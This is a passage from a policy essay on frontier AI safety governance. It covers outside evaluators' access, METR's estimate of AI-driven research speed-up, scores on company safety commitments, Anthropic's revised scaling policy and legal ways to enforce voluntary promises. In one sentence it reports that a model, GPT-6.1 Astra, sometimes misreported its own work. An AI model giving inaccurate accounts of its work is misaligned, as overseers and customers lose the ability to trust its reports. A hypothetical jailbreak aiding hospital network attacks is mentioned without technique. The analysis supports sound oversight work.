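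The strongest evidence for that conclusion is that the assessors have little contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule may well deter employees from reporting hidden problems.

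thezvi writes that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly over sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, also see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's public promise. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

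OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI ties the programme to its duties under the White House accord, which requires only independent assessment of a company's controls. The programme probably meets that standard, and it is useful because METR will examine training records that no test of a finished product could reveal. But it does not give assessors employee-like access, and OpenAI should either widen it or say openly that it has changed the promise.

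### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The review is still a useful test of what deep access can achieve. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

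METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain.

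METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR warned that its own estimate could be too high, since the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

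The finding bears on one of Anthropic's formal thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, that the company appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, an outside evaluator had thus raised a question the company might otherwise have answered in private.

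According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

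That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from every other expert. Anthropic could let a small team from UK AISI or another qualified evaluator read the full report on company computers and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would add some risk of a leak, but the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgment.

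## How far developers have kept their voluntary commitments

OpenAI's new outside assessors will not check whether it keeps its safety commitments, so evidence about its compliance, as with other developers, still comes mostly from public documents. These documents show fairly reliably whether a company has published a safety policy or a test report, but they show much less about whether a bad test result changed a release.

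### Scores based on public documents

Three studies have each scored many companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared companies' conduct with the 2023 commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies companies published after the Seoul summit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

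| Study | What it covers | Results | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators, company documents up to the end of 2024 | Average 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%) | A company that publishes no evidence scores zero, whatever it does in private |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies' safety frameworks, 65 criteria | Median 18%. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%) | The scores cover written promises, not conduct |
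| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, 37 indicators, evidence up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F | The grades combine compliance with many other subjects |

The White House scores are now a historical record, because the evidence ends in 2024 and the leading developers have since made more specific promises. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

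Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. A company may have good security but keep the details secret, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a zero doesn't prove that its weights were exposed. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models received the points automatically.

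Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company changed or delayed a model after a test went badly, because the commitments did not require either. The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had reason to advertise this anyway.

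The Seoul commitments included one promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 eventual signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had failed to do so. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the promise, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks in their early frameworks, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

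Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on what they commit each company to do, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Low scores therefore partly reflect how new AI risk management is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already promised.

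Many of the promises are also hard to break because most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause has kept its word once its managers have discussed one. A company that breaks strict promises could also score higher in this study than one that keeps modest promises, so a high score doesn't show that a company has behaved well.

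The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave its evidence to seven outside experts. They graded each company in six areas, decided for themselves how to weight the indicators, and explained their grades in writing. Several of their criticisms concern release decisions. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the top executives. xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to the decision to deploy.

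The overall grades are less useful for judging compliance because they also depend on military use of AI, whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement about superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could lose marks on all of these without breaking any promise about releases. The evidence also ends before the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the delays and cancellation later in 2026.

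### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests. The card came 22 days later and had only a brief section on safety, as TIME reports. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests, in which it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The delay mattered because this model passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks.

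Google said in early April that the release was "experimental", that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for its production launch. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, which was a public release by any ordinary definition.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google DeepMind told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, UK AISI received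 the model only after its release.

It is unclear whether Google broke a promise by publishing late. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about their risk assessments but sets no deadline. According to Fortune (2025), it also lets companies withhold details if publishing them would increase the danger, or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. PauseAI claimed only that the late report violated "the spirit" of the commitment.

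Its other, stronger charge concerned the signatories' promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models. Google did not answer when reporters asked directly in April whether it had given the model to government testers, and it gave a clear answer only in August, five months after the release. UK AISI's late access may not have broken any promise, but it matters more for safety, because an evaluator that first sees a model after launch cannot affect the decision to launch it.

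OpenAI and xAI drew similar complaints in 2025. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, though it said it had tested the tool rigorously beforehand. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August. OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". Nolan notes that other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks, so the argument was reasonable. But if companies can decide for themselves what counts as "frontier" or "experimental", they can exclude an awkward model from their promises without breaking them. The parliamentarians' letter proposed defining deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which is a good remedy for part of this problem.

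These cases are more than a year old, so they don't show that late reports are still normal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day the model launched.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some voluntary commitments include a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases, or is about to release, an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

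Suppose three developers each promise to keep a strong filter on biology questions unless a rival launches a comparable model without one. If the third developer drops its filter, the first two can drop theirs without breaking their promises, which would leave biology questions unfiltered at all three companies.

The argument for such clauses is fair and resembles the one for open weights. Restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one, and the careful developer also loses customers. But the developer must judge whether the rival's model is as capable and its safeguards are weaker, often with little information about either, and it has an interest in concluding that both are true. A developer that relies on such a clause should therefore publish its evidence and ask an outside evaluator to test both models.

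Conditions like these have become more common. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Some cited competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

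By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each wanted other well-resourced companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

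### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's promise is the clearest example of one that changed. In September 2023, the company became the first to publish a frontier safety policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

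Even then the promise had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader because Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also urge the US government to act.

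Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

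There is a large gap between these two situations. If several companies are close together and one has weak safeguards, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so the policy does not require it to delay. This may be the most likely situation, since Amodei says the leading American companies are close together.

For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed this research threshold by November 2026, so the conditions for a delay may already matter. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July, and version 3.4 (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

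#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some safeguards it might need later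 could also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, describes the security level needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Separating the finding from the duty to take these steps could make the company's reports more honest.

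#### The criticism and the defence

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore its promise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to publish why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If the argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. But Russell is right that the policy allows a release even when Anthropic considers the risk high.

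Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They point out that breaking the old promise would have been embarrassing, and that a pause would have been a powerful warning to governments. A report that admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would get less attention. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise without Anthropic's new duties, which include a risk report every three to six months that also covers internal models posing significant extra risks.

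But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. It could have used the exception instead, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its model added. They concluded that a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave in place a promise it won't follow. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. The change mainly weakened its commitments to future ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, which is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

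Anthropic's argument about competition justifies some flexibility, but it does not justify every part of the change. Developers should respond to unclear test results by improving the tests, and should keep the duty that applies when the danger is clear. Every developer can also make the argument about competition, and if they all accept it, none will be the first to pause.

The episode also shows that a promise does little to constrain a developer that can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been "easy to get the impression" of a binding commitment. Version 3.0 has the same weakness. The board must approve changes, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish them until the day they take effect. A developer could fix much of this by giving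 several months' notice before weakening a rule and applying the old rule to models it has already begun to train. If it needed to act faster, it could ask an outside evaluator to confirm the emergency.

### Restraint and the problem of verifying it

Developers have also held back when doing so put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training the next one. Anthropic did this nine months after dropping its promise to pause, so weakening the promise did not end its restraint. Anthropic also says its older policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, which it began using in May 2025.

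To verify that a safety finding delayed a release, an outsider would need to know the date planned before the finding, whether the product was otherwise ready, and whether the finding caused the change. The public has little independent evidence of any of these. A company short of computing power or behind on product quality could describe an ordinary delay as caution. Safety and commercial reasons can also coincide. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own work, which created a risk and would also have annoyed paying customers.

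This objection justifies doubt about how long a delay lasted and why it happened, but it gives less reason to doubt that the companies held back at all. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks and disclosed unflattering reasons. Anthropic told new shareholders about a six-week postponement, and a listed company takes a legal risk by misleading investors. Many employees at both companies would also know if the stories were false. It is fair to accept that the delays happened, but the companies' explanations remain unconfirmed.

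The public record is at least as likely to understate compliance as to overstate it. A developer that quietly delays a model gets no credit, because it usually has no reason to announce a missed launch date. Suppose testers report serious flaws in ten models. The developers hold back three, repair four before launch and release three without repairs. If the press later discovers the three bad releases but nothing about the other seven models, the public record shows three failures and no successes. If nobody discovers the bad releases, the record shows no problems. The developers behaved the same way in both cases, so neither record is a sound basis for a compliance score.

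More documents would only partly solve this, because companies abandon models for many reasons. A model may be too expensive, no better than the last one, or unsafe, and managers may consider all three in one meeting. A confidential record of each decision, written at the time, would be better evidence than an explanation given months later.

A company could prove what launch date it originally planned without revealing the date early. Before testing begins, it would write down the date and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short string calculated from the text. The hash does not reveal what the document says, provided the document includes some random characters. If the company later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The company could still cheat by writing down an unrealistically early date, or by preparing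 several plans and revealing the most convenient one. Giving a single plan to an evaluator in confidence would make both harder, especially if the evaluator can see whether staff were really working towards that date.

The same evaluator could check the decision itself. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes several ways to do this. A reviewer can grade the company's promises as written, but vague promises leave a lot of room for interpretation. Or the company, or a firm it hires, can first turn the promises into specific controls. For example, "consider outside findings before release" could become a rule that nobody may approve a launch until the board has the evaluator's report and someone has recorded a response to each serious finding. A reviewer could then compare the dates on the report, the response and the approval.

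Anthropic has promised that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review will not judge the quality of the company's decisions, so it could confirm that the right people approved a risk report but not whether they should have accepted the risk. To check whether the company also held models back, the reviewer would need to see records of models that the company never released.

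## How voluntary expectations can be enforced

A reviewer who discovers that a developer has broken its own safety policy can usually report the breach but not punish it. Regulators, customers and investors can sometimes punish the developer. Breaking a voluntary commitment may still have legal consequences, because existing law covers broken contracts and misleading claims.

The table compares five ways to put pressure on a developer that ignores a finding.

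| Means | Who can act | What they must show | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in a testing agreement | The evaluator or agency that signed it | The developer broke a specific term | Whatever the agreement provides, or damages | No public case |
| Government purchasing | The agency that buys the model | The developer failed a condition of the contract | Loss of the contract, and damages for knowingly false statements | California certifies AI vendors that sell to the state |
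| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | A claim or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead them | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking the order | Several cases over false claims about AI products |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, often made knowingly or recklessly | Fines and damages | Cases over exaggerated claims about AI |
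| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A national security risk, in the department's judgement | Civil and criminal penalties | Once against a frontier developer |

Of these five, only export controls have forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model. Anthropic had to withdraw one in June 2026, and officials did not have to show that it had broken a promise. The other four depend much more on what the developer said or signed beforehand.

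### Contracts and government purchasing

A testing agreement can define exactly what the developer must do. For example, a developer could agree not to release a model until it had answered each serious finding in writing. If it released the model anyway, the evaluator could sue for breach of contract. But the evaluator would rarely have lost money, so it might win little, and the case would probably last much longer than the dispute over the launch.

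The agreement should therefore include a quicker remedy. The simplest is to give the evaluator the right to publish the finding, without attack instructions, if the developer releases the model before answering it. A private evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill may hesitate to use this right. A government agency could insist on it more easily, but the US agreements, as announced, do not require developers to answer findings.

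Governments can also refuse to buy a model unless its developer responds to test results. According to Ropes & Gray, the June 2026 executive order directs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services, including the most capable cyber models. CISA could apply a similar condition by helping them get a model only if its developer has responded in writing to every serious finding.

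California set up its certification scheme for AI vendors in April 2026. The scheme covers only companies that sell to the state, but Ropes & Gray expect such standards to influence what other customers demand. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation also includes a purchasing condition, which Khan warns relies on test methods that do not exist yet.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses if the lie mattered to the decision to pay. A signed statement to a government customer that "we have repaired every serious finding" could therefore carry more legal risk than the same sentence in a blog post.

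Government purchasing has two weaknesses as a way to enforce voluntary expectations. A developer can give up government sales and still release the model to everyone else, and officials can use their buying power for unrelated purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, did not concern an evaluation finding. Written conditions that apply equally to every vendor would make such pressure easier to challenge.

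### How a public promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", which means likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product.

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, states on its website: "We fix every serious problem that outside testers find before we release a model." An evaluator then reports a jailbreak that gets Larkfield's new model to help attack hospital networks. Larkfield's engineers agree the problem is serious and estimate fixing it will take five weeks. The company launches the model the next day, leaves the promise on its website and doesn't tell customers about the jailbreak.

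The first element is easy to show, because the promise is an express claim and a customer who reads it will probably believe that the model has no known serious flaw. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was fooled. Larkfield's silence may also count as a deceptive omission, because the promise is misleading without the fact it left out.

The second element depends on how a reasonable customer would understand the promise. Larkfield's promise is specific, so most people would take it literally. Larkfield could not rely on a qualification buried in a long policy document, because the FTC considers the overall impression and knows that many people do not read the fine print. If Larkfield sold mainly to hospitals, the FTC would ask how a reasonable hospital buyer would read the promise.

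Materiality would also be easy to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and gives special weight to claims about safety. Another agency's finding about a product may also be material, which could help the FTC if the jailbreak report came from a government evaluator. None of the three elements requires proof that Larkfield intended to deceive anyone or that an attacker used the jailbreak.

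The case against Larkfield would be weaker if the facts were different. If Larkfield had said "We consider all outside findings", the statement would be true even if managers had discussed the report for only ten minutes. "We build the world's most trustworthy AI" is probably "puffery", an obvious exaggeration that the FTC generally ignores. If Larkfield had honestly judged the flaw to be minor, the two sides would argue about what customers understood by "serious". The FTC would find it very hard to act on a promise made only in a confidential letter to an evaluator, since no customer saw it.

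Enforcing promises through deception law gives company lawyers a reason to make the promises vaguer, because a careful developer that publishes exact rules takes on more legal risk than a careless one that publishes none. Deception law therefore works best alongside a separate duty to publish specific rules.

#### Precedents and penalties

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) cites the agency's cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The article argues that the FTC could enforce the White House commitments of July 2023 the same way, because company leaders affirmed them in public and some companies repeated them on their own websites. It concedes that many of the pledges leave "wiggle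 room" and that most of the agency's privacy cases end in settlements. Courts have therefore had few chances to test the argument.

The FTC has also applied the principle to AI. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency warned that companies selling access to models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, lists recent actions over claims about AI performance against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Workado and Evolv Technologies, which sells scanners that detect weapons. A case against Larkfield would differ from these because it would concern what the company did before launch rather than what its product could do.

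The same principle could apply to the Joint Commitment of September 2026. President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and much of its text only sets out what companies "should" do. A company that merely signed it would be difficult to pursue, but one that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would be much easier to pursue.

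Penalties for a first violation are modest. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's usual power to seek injunctions does not let it get money from first-time violators, though the agency can still win refunds for consumers by a slower route in some cases. A company that breaks an FTC order can be fined for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The maximum fine per violation was $46,517 in 2022 and rises with inflation.

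The FTC can ask a court for an injunction when it believes a company is about to break the law. In theory, this could stop Larkfield's launch, but the FTC would need to learn about a confidential finding within days. Even then, a judge might only order Larkfield to correct its website, because deception law covers the company's claim and largely doesn't address the danger of the model itself.

Section 5's ban on "unfair" practices could apply more broadly, because it doesn't depend on a promise. The FTC would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Those points are much harder to prove before anyone has been hurt.

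### The FTC inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents.

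On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to produce information. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each was about 50 pages long and that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

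By 4 November, the FTC had not announced any formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC could compare the safeguard documents with the marketing materials to see whether the companies' public claims matched their conduct. But it has not said it is examining promises about evaluation findings, and its public statements and the reporting suggest it is more interested in incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency currently avoids legal theories that might slow innovation while keeping its power over deceptive claims. A case about a plainly broken promise would fit that approach better than one based on a new theory about dangerous capabilities.

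FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should be held accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. He also said records of the incidents showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, companies may find it harder to blame the harm on unpredictable models.

Ferguson also co-chairs an AI task force that the president created, which raises a question about independence. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. But the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI received a similar demand for documents. The inquiry could affect both companies even if the FTC never brings a case. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

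State attorneys general can act under consumer-protection laws much like Section 5, without waiting for the FTC. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Their case concerns harm to children who use ChatGPT, but the same laws could cover a broken promise about testing.

### What investors can enforce

Securities law became more relevant on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. The sale raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that sells shares to the public files a document describing its business and risks. If that document contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue without proving intent to mislead. For most later statements, they must prove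 that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The SEC can also sue, without proving that any investor lost money.

Suppose Larkfield were a listed company and told investors that it always repairs serious flaws before launch. If attackers then used the hospital jailbreak and Larkfield's shares fell by 20%, investors could argue that the false statement had kept the price too high. If the price never fell, they would have little to claim, however dangerous the launch had been.

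Securities law could make executives at listed companies more careful about safety claims, because these companies have many shareholders with a financial reason to look for false ones. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented how they used AI, though those cases did not involve promises about evaluation findings.

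### Laws that build on developers' own frameworks

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must explain how the company uses outside evaluators and how it reviews risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model.

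When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

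If Larkfield were large enough to be covered and had put its promise in its framework, California would only need to show that Larkfield had not followed the promise, not that it had misled anyone. But the law mostly lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are, and a developer can weaken its own rules if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, so a profitable launch could easily be worth more than the penalty.

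New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and closely follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

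Khan also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the "recent and pending" state laws that OpenAI wants to turn into a federal one. OpenAI's plan would add a yearly audit by an independent company to check whether a developer follows its framework. Khan points out that the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and that hardly any companies are yet qualified to do the audits.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state official block a release because a model did badly on a test. SB 315 probably doesn't either, since OpenAI proposes all three as the foundation for a federal system in which developers would still make the final decision on release.

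Federal policy could also weaken state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company that steers a model's answers to comply with a state law might be deceiving consumers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* warns that the proposal could substantially affect these laws. The International Center for Law & Economics argues, however, that a company can generally obey both the state laws and the FTC Act. The proposal poses little direct threat to SB 53's main duties, which concern risk management and reporting rather than the content of ordinary answers.

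#### The European Union

The EU AI Act provides stronger enforcement. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

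If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to mitigate it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. The Commission can therefore have a model taken off the European market, but developers do not need its approval before launch. If it learns of a problem only when the model comes out, some harm may already have happened.

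The Act also lets the Commission make a developer's offer legally binding when, during talks about a systemic risk, the developer offers to take specific mitigation measures. No comparable legal mechanism backed the four commitments Anthropic made to the US government after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it can adapt quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. According to Business Standard, the body would test for cyber, biological and agentic risks, such as attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would also update its tests every quarter, which is more often than any legislature could rewrite a law.

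A law could require testing and let an agency choose the tests, but this only partly answers the argument, because American agencies must usually consult the public and justify changes to binding rules. Khan values that process because it makes rules predictable and harder for industry to control, though it would still be too slow for individual test questions. The law should therefore require developers to test and to respond to findings, and leave the technical content flexible.

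Voluntary agreements can also start sooner than laws. Legislators would have to define terms such as "severe risk" and "critical safety incident", and Khan shows how long this can take. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. But developers already publish safety frameworks and test reports, so a law could require these in a standard form almost immediately. An early start is also of limited value if the agreement does not cover what happens after a bad test result.

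A third argument is that developers cooperate more when they don't fear punishment. Companies may show an adviser weaknesses that they would hide from a regulator. This argument is serious because evaluators depend on information that only developers have. A voluntary system might also attract foreign developers, although Ropes & Gray notes that some may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. A law could encourage disclosure by protecting companies that promptly report flaws and by punishing concealment more heavily than honest mistakes. Voluntary testing has not removed the fear of punishment, as the June export order showed.

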